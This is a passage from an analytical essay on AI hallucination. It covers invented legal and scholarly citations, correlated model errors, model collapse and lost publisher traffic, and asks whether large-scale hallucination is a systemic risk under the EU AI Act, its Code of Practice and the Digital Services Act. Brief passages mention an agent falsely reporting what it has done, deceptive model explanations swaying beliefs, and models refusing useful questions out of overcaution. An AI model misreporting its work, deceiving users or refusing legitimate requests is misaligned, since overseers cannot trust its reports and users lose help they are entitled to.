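The count also leaves out how the errors are distributed and what people would have read instead. Ten million different mistakes about recipes and football scores would mostly go unnoticed, but one wrong polling date given to ten million voters could affect an election. And if people's other sources were wrong 3% of the time, switching to the chatbot would have spared them 5 million false answers a day.

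### Whether readers check

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are probably the most widely seen AI answers. Google reports that they have more than 2 billion users. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches run over 40 days in March and April 2026. A summary appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

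The researchers split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, so the combined 11% is not an error rate. The credibility of a cited site had little to do with whether the summary matched it, so readers can't safely judge a summary by the names of its sources.

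Few readers seem to look beyond an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed browsing data from a panel of users and reported that they very rarely clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. These figures don't show that users believed the summaries, since some may have already known the answer or ignored the summary.

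Experiments can test more directly whether people believe false answers. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to research products with either an ordinary search engine or one based on a language model. Those using the language model worked faster and were about as accurate on routine questions. When the model was wrong, however, they tended to accept its answer and made worse decisions. Colour-coding the answers by the model's confidence helped them notice errors, which supports Yona and colleagues' proposal that models should label uncertain answers.

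### Invented cases in court

Courts provide unusually good evidence of errors entering a record, because an opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every citation. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports that it had 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

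Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). A separate British list reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

New cases now seem to be declining. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

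The latest counts are probably too low. The four quarterly counts add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, yet the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin presumably found many of the other 254 later, and will likely find more from recent quarters too. The fall between the first and third quarters may be real, but it is too early to draw conclusions from the fourth.

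Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", which is a useful corrective to the headlines. But the database misses any invented case that nobody noticed, and a chatbot's subtler legal mistakes, such as misreading a real judgment, are harder to spot than a case that does not exist.

False citations in legal briefs do harm even when the judge catches them. Judge Linda Kevins of New York wrote that they waste the court's and the other side's time and money, and may harm the reputation of judges falsely named as having written invented opinions (AFP, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). Charlotin told AFP that some of the lawyers involved still won because they were right on the merits.

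Some of the invented authorities end up in legal research databases, presumably because judges quote invented cases when they reject them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases represent them. They do little harm there if they are clearly marked as fake, but otherwise they could mislead the next person or chatbot to search the database.

### Invented references in research

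Scientific papers contain many more references than court filings, and fewer people have a motive to check them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the online collections arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They looked up each reference's title in scholarly databases and recorded the share that had no match.

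Some references had no match even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022, so the researchers subtracted it and treated the later excess as invented. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% to 0.39% of references in three of the collections and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. The researchers estimate that there were about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers contain only a few, which suggests that authors accepted a chatbot's list without checking every item.

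Audits disagree on how many invented references appear in biomedical papers. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compare audits by Topaz and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. The first, published in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 invented references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,100 in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in over three years.

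Differences in method explain much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number and confirmed suspicious ones by hand, so they would miss invented references that had neither. Zhao and colleagues count an excess without identifying which references are fake, so anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate their estimate.

Both found a steep rise in invented references. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Conferences on AI and computing show the same trend. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent event. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that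 invented references at one computing education conference rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

A careless audit can greatly exaggerate the problem. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were phantoms. Its author later checked the source files of 50 surveys and found a rate of about 0.14%. The original figure was an artefact of how the software had extracted and classified the references.

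Existing safeguards catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

Automated checking would help, but false alarms are a serious obstacle. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. At the same rates, in a set of 10,000 references of which 27 were invented, roughly the proportion in PubMed Central, it would catch about 26 invented ones and flag about 5,060 real ones. About one warning in 200 would be correct. The test used three documents, so the false alarm rate is uncertain, but even a rate of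 5% would produce about 19 false warnings for each correct one.

It is unclear how much invented references distort science. An invented reference can accompany a true claim, in which case it mainly harms readers who look for it. Invented references also distort credit somewhat, because the real researchers they name have on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

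Similar errors have turned up outside academia. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes AI hallucinations in a report by the consultancy KPMG, and Zhao and colleagues point to fake references in a US government report on children's health. These examples show that large organisations can miss such errors, but nobody has a count of consultancy and government reports, so the error rate is unknown.

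### When models make the same mistake

Checking one chatbot's answer by asking another works only if the second tends to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

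Part of this agreement may not be error. If an answer key is wrong, the best models will agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, for people as well as models. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern on a different test, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

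Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often they all fail. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), compared with about 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, and the models may each have given a different wrong answer, which would do less to create a shared false belief than one repeated error.

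Checking a model's answer against other models' answers works much better for invented details. Naser found that the share of references that were real rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same one. Models seldom invent the same title independently because there are countless possible titles, whereas a multiple-choice test has only a few wrong options. But models agree on some kinds of invented details more than others. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of made-up software components, found that more than one model produced 55% of the invented modules but only 25% of the other inventions.

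Asking several chatbots the same question is a good way to expose a made-up reference, but it works poorly for popular misconceptions. These misconceptions are more worrying for public information because the chatbots' agreement would look like confirmation.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined whether people absorb the errors that models share. It tested three older models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. It then looked at 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts had moved towards the models' predictions, but no more than one would expect from people learning what was going to happen.

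This is only weak evidence against an influence. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also much better forecasters than the three models, so the users had little reason to defer to the models. The users' errors before ChatGPT also closely resembled the models' errors across five topics, so the models may have learned some of their biases from people.

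### AI text in search results and training data

An AI-written page can influence another chatbot as soon as a search engine finds it. *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026), a blog post from The AI Downside, describes an audit by Trellner Research of 215,128 machine-made pages recommending business software. The network behind them had reportedly become the third-largest source of evidence for Perplexity's product recommendations. The post is anonymous and critical of AI, so the exact ranking needs confirmation. But publishing such pages is cheap, and the method would work on any topic that few reliable sites cover.

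The same material can return to models through training. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each mainly on the output of the one before. The later models became steadily worse, and rare content disappeared first because a sample can miss it. For example, if 1% of texts mention a rare disease and the next model is trained on a random sample of 100, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A model trained only on that sample could not pass on information about the disease to later models.

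Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not normally throw away their old data. In a simple statistical model, linear regression, they compared replacing the data in each generation with adding new data to the old. If E is the error of the first model, then after n generations

error with replacement = n × E

error with accumulation ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E < 1.65 × E.

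After 20 generations, replacement gives an error of 20E, while accumulation keeps it below 1.65E. Their experiments with language models showed the same contrast. These results are convincing evidence against the prediction of total collapse. But *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), found that in a similar statistical setting even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Keeping the real data therefore prevents runaway decline, but the synthetic data can still do harm.

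Leading models have become more accurate while AI text has spread across the web, so there is no sign yet of a general collapse. Developers can also filter their data and use synthetic examples they have checked.

Avoiding collapse doesn't solve the problem of individual falsehoods. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of invented references in Google Scholar, which lists them because other papers cite them. Researchers who use Google Scholar to check a reference could mistake a fake for a real work. A model trained on papers that cite a fake reference might also learn it, and repetition makes that more likely. The team did not test whether newer models have learned any of the references it found.

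### Fewer visits to the original sources

AI answers depend on people who report, research and write, many of whom earn money when readers visit their pages. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. The comparison of 8% with 15% above is weaker evidence, because people may click less anyway on the kinds of questions that trigger an overview. Xu and colleagues also cite an estimate that overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

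At least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite carry advertising, so a lost visit often means lost income. A survey of premium publishers found that visits from Google fell by a median of 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for a 70% fall in its advertising revenue. These reports are less reliable than the experiment because publishers' traffic also falls for other reasons.

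AI answers on a publisher's own site can lead readers to open more articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment with 37,561 *Washington Post* readers, some of whom saw AI answers above the paper's usual search results. These readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles overall. Their reading also covered more topics, and the share who encountered the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%.

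That is good evidence that AI answers don't have to isolate readers from each other. But all the extra searches stayed within one newspaper's archive, whereas Google or Perplexity would keep them on its own service. The study also measured which topics the answers covered, not whether they were accurate, and a wrong answer does more harm when it reaches more readers.

Over the long term, publishers' lost income could reduce original reporting and leave chatbots with only weak sources on more topics. Each step is plausible, but subscriptions, donations or payments from AI companies could replace some of the income, and nobody has yet traced a worse chatbot answer to a publisher's loss of traffic.

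### Chatbots as a source of corrections

People believed false things and cited papers carelessly long before chatbots, so a fair assessment has to compare AI answers with the alternatives. Some comparisons favour AI. Xu and colleagues found that sites cited in AI Overviews were on average more credible than the other first-page results, and in NPR's test chatbots handled foreign propaganda better than search engines did.

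Conversations with a model can also correct beliefs people already hold. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true.

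This result is impressive because many psychologists had thought such beliefs largely immune to evidence. But the researchers had instructed the model to debunk the theories, and models can also persuade people of false claims. Danry and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhao and colleagues, found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Models are evidently good at changing minds, so whether they help depends largely on how accurate their answers are and what users and operators ask them to do.

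### Measured and assumed links

The links between a single false answer and damage to public information have very different support:

| Link | What researchers have measured | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept false answers | Few clicks on sources; worse decisions in an experiment | How often people act on false answers in daily life |
| Errors enter records | Court cases and invented references | How often they change a judgment or a scientific conclusion |
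| Models share errors | Agreement on tests and forecasts | That many users adopt the same false belief as a result |
| AI text returns to models | Machine-made pages in search; fakes in Google Scholar | That current models have become less accurate because of it |
| Publishers lose readers | Fewer clicks in a randomised experiment | That less reporting follows and makes answers worse |

The evidence is strongest for the first effect of each mechanism and weakest for the collective harms that concern Hacker and colleagues. None of these studies measured a loss of trust in courts, journals or the press. Invented references would be a good way to trace a complete chain of effects, because a made-up title is easy to recognise. Researchers could pick several hundred, record when each first appeared, and then search for them in later papers, scholarly databases and the answers of models trained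 afterwards.

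## Whether hallucination can be a systemic risk in law

Even if researchers traced every step from false answers to damaged public information, the damage would count as a "systemic risk" under the AI Act only if it met the definition in Article 3(65). The definition has three parts, which the Code of Practice repeats as "essential characteristics":

1. The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
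2. It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm, actual or reasonably foreseeable, to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

A harm must meet every part of the legal definition to be a systemic risk in law, however serious it is. This applies even to harms caused by models that the Act classifies as models "with systemic risk".

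Researchers often use "systemic risk" more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for risks that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. A gradual loss of reliable public information would probably qualify, whichever models caused it.

### Three readings of "specific"

Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to read the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those at the level of the most advanced models:

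| Reading | Test | Help with cyberattacks | Large-scale hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Does this kind of risk exist only in the most advanced models? | Fails, since older models can help attackers too | Fails |
| Level | Is the risk significantly higher in the most advanced models? | Passes if they help attackers much more | Uncertain |
| Presence | Does the risk come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if others share it? | Passes | Passes, since it comes from writing text |

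The category reading can hardly be right, because it would exclude nearly everything the rules are meant to address. It would exclude hacking and disinformation, for example, because older models could already give some help with both.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open test, such as the presence reading, but conclude that the level reading prevails. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so risk comes in degrees. Recital 110 in the Act's explanatory preamble also describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities. Against the presence reading, they cite the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which assume that high-impact capabilities are specific to the most advanced models. They add that the Act identifies these capabilities through benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation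 were one of them.

Their conclusion is convincing, although one supporting argument is weak. They point to narrow capabilities on the Code's list, such as cyber offence, but the same list includes using tools and processing several kinds of media, which many lesser models can do. The Code is also voluntary, so it can't determine what the Act means.

A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* also treats high-impact capabilities as advanced general ability. It proposes deriving a capability measure from diverse benchmarks and using it to identify which models have such capabilities. Such a measure would be a poor guide to how readily a model guesses, because models of similar ability differ so much in how often they abstain.

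Under the level reading, if a new model invented drug doses exactly as often as its predecessors, and patients believed it exactly as often, the danger would not be specific to advanced models. Oddly, it would therefore not be systemic, even if it were very high.

### The narrow road for hallucination

Hacker and colleagues find a paradox when they apply this test to hallucination. They cite research in which hallucination rates fall with model size and with each generation. One comparison found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. These rates are still high enough to matter, but a risk that declines as models advance doesn't look specific to the most advanced ones. The figures are old, though more recent tests also show lower error rates among the leading models.

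They see one way hallucination could still count as a systemic risk. An advanced model may state a falsehood more convincingly and support it with sources that seem correct but mislead, so that people are more likely to act on it. Whether this happens depends on the situation, and they conclude that the argument leaves "a narrow road" at best. If the argument fails, they see a regulatory gap. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some medical or recruitment tools, would still have to manage hallucination under Article 9, but many ordinary chatbot uses are not on the Act's high-risk lists.

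Hacker and colleagues are more willing to count discrimination as a systemic risk. They describe the evidence on whether bias grows with model size as mixed, but conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more, which increases the harm. Wider use and greater trust also increase the harm from false answers. Hacker and colleagues also cite the Code's mention of discrimination in its appendices on types and sources of risk, but the same two appendices mention false content and hallucination.

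Errors clearly fall as models improve, while bias may not. Wider use and greater trust therefore have more improvement to outweigh in the case of hallucination, but they could still outweigh it. So either hallucination can qualify as a systemic risk more easily than Hacker and colleagues suggest, or discrimination can do so less easily than they suggest.

### When fewer errors do more harm

A model that makes fewer mistakes can still cause more harm if people ask it more questions and believe more of its answers. In simplified form,

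false answers acted on = questions × error rate × share of false answers that users act on.

Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| | Older model | Advanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Important questions per day | 20 million | 100 million |
| Error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Share of false answers that users act on | 20% | 50% |
| False answers acted on, per 1,000 questions | 20 | 20 |
| False answers acted on, per day | 400,000 | 2 million |

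The advanced model causes five times as many harmful mistakes, although its error rate is less than half the other model's. The risk per question is the same for both models, so the whole increase comes from additional use.

Additional use alone probably doesn't make a risk specific to advanced capabilities. People choose a model partly because it is good, but price and default settings matter too. A company could put a small, cheap model above its search results and reach more people than the most advanced model does. Article 3(65) also lists reach separately, as a reason why a risk may affect the market, which suggests that reach shouldn't satisfy the specificity requirement as well. However, Samwald and colleagues included a precautionary principle in the Code, under which signatories should take extrapolations of current adoption rates into account when they identify systemic risks.

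Greater reliance is a better argument. If users acted on 80% of the advanced model's false answers instead of 50%, there would be 32 harmful mistakes per 1,000 questions, against 20 for the older model. The risk per question would be 60% higher because the advanced model writes convincingly. The error rate in this example fell by a factor of 2.5, so the advanced model would be riskier per question only if reliance grew by more than that.

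Researchers could test this by giving people the same tasks with either an older or a newer model and counting the false claims they still relied on at the end. The consumer-choice experiment described earlier showed that people tend to accept wrong answers, but it compared a language model with a search engine, not with a weaker model.

Advanced models may also cause harm through tasks that lesser models cannot do. For example, only a model that can draft a complete merger agreement can include an invented legal precedent in one. False claims deep in long pieces of expert work may be rare, but they could be harmful and hard to find. They fit the word "specific" in the definition better than wrong answers to everyday questions do, so a provider looking for hallucinations that meet the definition should probably start with them.

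Plainly invented references, one form of source obscuring, are not specific to advanced models, since weaker models also produce them and a search tool reduces the problem. But a long, polished report with dozens of working links, some of which don't support the text, requires a capable model and would take a reader hours to check. Such misleading sources would raise the share of false answers that people act on. The case for treating hallucination as a systemic risk may therefore depend largely on source obscuring.

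### Impact on the Union market

The phrase "Union market" could cover economic interests alone. Hacker and colleagues trace that narrow reading to the AI Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that harmonise the internal market. They prefer a broader reading, in which the market is a space that law creates and regulates, with fundamental rights as one of its foundations. Harm to those rights would then affect the market even if nobody lost money. They admit that the wording of Article 3(65) doesn't settle the question, because it still calls for a market impact separate from the harm to rights.

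The broad reading would make it easier to include damage to democratic debate, which is hard to express in money. But large-scale hallucination could also qualify under the narrow reading. Hacker and colleagues argue that discrimination distorts hiring and lending. False answers could similarly lead people to buy the wrong product or make firms pay for extra checking. It would be difficult to show that the effect was significant, and Article 3(65) gives no threshold for significance.

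Source obscuring has a more direct economic effect, because publishers sell subscriptions and advertising across the Union. If an assistant credits the wrong newspaper or gives no link, the publisher that did the reporting can lose readers and income. But many readers are satisfied with the answer itself and don't follow even a correct link. The field experiment on Google's AI Overviews measured lost clicks, but we don't know how many better attribution would have saved.

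### Spread across the value chain

Hallucination most easily meets the definition's requirement that a risk can spread. If a law firm's drafting tool, a hospital's chatbot and a news app all use the same model, all three can inherit its tendency to guess. The tendency spreads rather than any particular claim, so each may produce different falsehoods. A company can reduce the tendency by adding search or a human check, but the definition requires only that the risk can spread.

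Whether source obscuring can be a systemic risk depends on its form. A company that builds a search product on a model often controls which pages the model sees and how links appear, so bad links may come from that product and not affect other products built on the model. But when the model leaves out something that influenced its answer, the company may not know about the influence and so be unable to disclose it to users.

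### The Code's two routes

Signatories to the Code always treat four specified risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Any other risk enters through the open route described earlier, in which signatories list risks and decide which are systemic. Signatories don't have to show that a specified risk meets the three-part definition, but they can drop any other risk that they decide doesn't meet it.

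The open route offers some support for treating hallucination as a systemic risk. Appendix 1.1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their list, including risks from false content and risks to democratic processes, public mental health, and freedom of expression and information. Recital 110 of the Act, as quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), also names the dissemination of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among its examples of systemic risk. So it would be hard to argue that false content can never qualify. But a recital can't replace the test in Article 3(65), and "dissemination" describes a campaign better than a private answer to one user.

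The next step is harder. Besides the three essential characteristics, the Code lists six contributing ones that inform the decision. They give a mixed result for large-scale hallucination:

| Contributing characteristic | Large-scale hallucination |
|---|---|
| Increases with capability | Error rates suggest not, but convincing errors may do more harm |
| Increases with reach | Yes |
| Can materialise rapidly | Yes for a wrong polling date on election day, no for a slow loss of trust |
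| Can trigger other risks or chain reactions | Plausible, as when later papers copy an invented reference |
| Hard to reverse | A provider can update a model, but not the records its errors have entered |
| A few actors or events cause disproportionate harm | Usually not, because the harm comes from many small errors |

The Code doesn't specify how many of these characteristics a risk needs, so two careful providers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

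Outside summaries also emphasise the specified risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must always assess the four specified risks and are "also expected" to identify others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the four require particular attention. Hacker and colleagues are unsure whether providers and the AI Office will examine hallucination in practice. Their concern is reasonable, but they go too far in saying that the Code recognises hallucination as a potential systemic risk, since the appendix they cite lists it only as a possible source of such risk.

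### How hallucination can feed a specified risk

Hallucination can also be relevant as a cause of one of the four specified risks. The closest is harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as the risk of "enabling" the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot that invents a polling date has no strategy, so its mistake alone doesn't fit this description, but the strategy can belong to a person who uses the model.

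The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that a campaign may get false claims from a model even if it only asks the model to argue as convincingly as possible, for example against a vaccine. If the model made those claims up, its tendency to hallucinate has contributed to a deliberate campaign.

Source obscuring fits the description even better. The drafters were particularly concerned about influences that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. If a propaganda network fills a gap in news coverage with its own articles, and a chatbot summarises them without identifying the source, readers can't tell where the information came from. A provider that assesses manipulation should therefore test whether its model discloses such sources, even if it has concluded that hallucination isn't a systemic risk in its own right.

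Reducing hallucination would lower some of the other three risks but might raise others by making the model more useful to attackers. The chemical and biological category covers accidents as well as attacks, so an invented storage temperature could contribute to harm. But invented steps would probably hinder someone trying to build a weapon, and invented software flaws would probably hinder a hacker. For loss of control, the main concern would be an agent that falsely reports what it has done, because people can't reliably direct a system whose reports they can't trust.

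### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, has a concept of systemic risk that suits false information better. The DSA applies its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 34 lists four groups of risks that these services must assess: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being.

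Unlike the AI Act, the DSA doesn't require a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced services or to affect the Union market. The DSA is also mainly concerned with spread among users, whereas the AI Act is concerned with spread from a model into other products. Hacker and colleagues place false claims about candidates or voting procedures in the DSA's election category, and false statements about individuals under fundamental rights. They think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does. However, critics they cite warn that the DSA's open list leaves the meaning of systemic risk open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms.

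Until recently it was unclear whether these duties would apply to chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot classified this way, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

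According to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA) because it can respond to users' queries, including by searching the web. But much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, and that these are only a fraction of its users there.

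Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, illustrates the boundary with an election. A request to name the candidates should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even if misinformation comes up. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the conversation, because Article 34 also covers risks from a service's "related systems". The Commission's designation of Snapchat is a precedent against including it, because that designation covered the social network and not the messaging. The Commission can at least investigate, because ChatGPT's designation gives it powers to examine related systems.

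A model is most likely to invent an answer when it relies on memory, and that is the part of ChatGPT whose status under the DSA is in doubt. When it searches, it invents less but can still repeat false stories and misattribute them. For now, the DSA therefore covers repeated misinformation and poor sourcing more clearly than invented answers.

The DSA gives a further basis for treating source obscuring as a systemic risk, because Article 34 names media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine conclude that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's citations affect the visibility of publishers. The designation will also allow vetted researchers to request internal data for studies of systemic risk. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, is already using this right to examine whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites.

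A case against Meta gives some idea of how strictly the Commission might apply these duties. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission objected that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of scam advertisements. It also found Meta's countermeasures inadequate, although the risk had remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. The findings are preliminary and don't concern chatbots. But if the Commission took the same approach to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to do more than mention false answers in a report.

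### Recital 118 and the gap between the two laws

When a general-purpose model is part of a very large platform or search engine, both the AI Act and the DSA may apply. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate work. If a company complies with the DSA's risk-management rules, regulators should presume that it has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge in the model.

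For hallucination, this makes the scope of the DSA assessment very important. Some examples show how the laws might apply to false answers:

| Situation | Systemic-risk rules of the DSA | Systemic-risk rules of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT searches the web and gives a wrong polling date | Covered from January 2027 | Possible through the open route; the presumption may apply |
| ChatGPT misstates a candidate's record from memory | Disputed | Possible through the open route |
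| A hospital tool built on the same model invents a dose | Not covered | Possible through the open route |
| A small model in a little-used chatbot invents references | Not covered | Not covered |

The second situation could go unassessed under both laws. OpenAI might leave conversation out of its DSA assessment because the designation concerns search, and then rely on that assessment for the AI Act. The exception in Recital 118 should prevent this, but it applies only if somebody identifies the missing risk.

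Hacker and colleagues argue that the presumption makes sense only if companies assess the two kinds of risk together. A company that adds AI summaries to a search engine would have to examine how search changes the effect of the model's errors and how the model changes the risks of search. This seems right, because a false answer that is harmless in a laboratory test can matter a great deal at the top of a results page.

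### The dispute over scope

The negotiators of the Code also disagreed more broadly about what systemic risk should mean. According to Hacker and colleagues, some wanted to concentrate on extreme risks to society, while others wanted equal attention to harms that already affect people, including violations of fundamental rights. They call the result a compromise, but complain that fundamental rights hardly appear among the four specified risks. In their view, the systematic production of false information could threaten democratic institutions on a comparable scale.

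They also object to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. A model can lose its systemic-risk status when a better one appears, even though its users and errors stay the same. Some serious harms also come from models that were never near the frontier, such as image generators that people use to make fake nude pictures.

The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs defended a narrow scope on legal grounds. In the statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they based their assumption that few providers would be covered on the specificity requirement, which they called the core of the Act's definition. This is a strong argument about how to read the text, and Hacker and colleagues largely agree with that reading, but it doesn't show that the text is good policy.

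Practical reasons also favor a narrow scope. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could do irreversible harm in a single incident, whereas most false answers do little damage. Few staff can evaluate such dangers, and a long list of risks could fill their time with paperwork. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that including rights-based risks would make providers' costs harder to calculate. Other laws already address some information harms, and a regulator that judges whether answers are true could threaten freedom of information. A provider under pressure to avoid every falsehood might make its model refuse to answer useful questions, which would also harm users.

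These are good reasons to prioritize the most serious risks, but not to ignore false information. The DSA's duty to assess systemic risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines, so it doesn't cover the hospital tool in the example above. Providers can also measure how often a model guesses or invents a reference without needing a regulator to rule on disputed political facts.

Hacker and colleagues propose separating the question of which risks are systemic from the question of which providers must manage them, which the Act treats as one. Lawmakers could drop the requirements that a risk be specific to frontier capabilities and affect the Union market, while still limiting the duties to providers above a certain size or compute threshold. Small developers would face no new burden, and the few large providers could no longer exclude a widespread harm just because older models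 also cause it. Large providers would have more risks to assess, but the Code's principle of proportionality would let them spend less effort on the milder ones. The change would require amending Article 3(65), since neither the Code nor the Commission's guidelines can change the definition.

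## What the law requires of developers and what they report

Under the current definition, each signatory to the Code decides for itself whether large-scale hallucination is a systemic risk of its model. Much depends on that decision if, for example, a signatory's new model nearly always guesses when it doesn't know the answer and other companies plan to build health chatbots on it.

### Before release

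The provider first needs a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, the provider must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. The framework must explain how the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, but the provider chooses the criteria.

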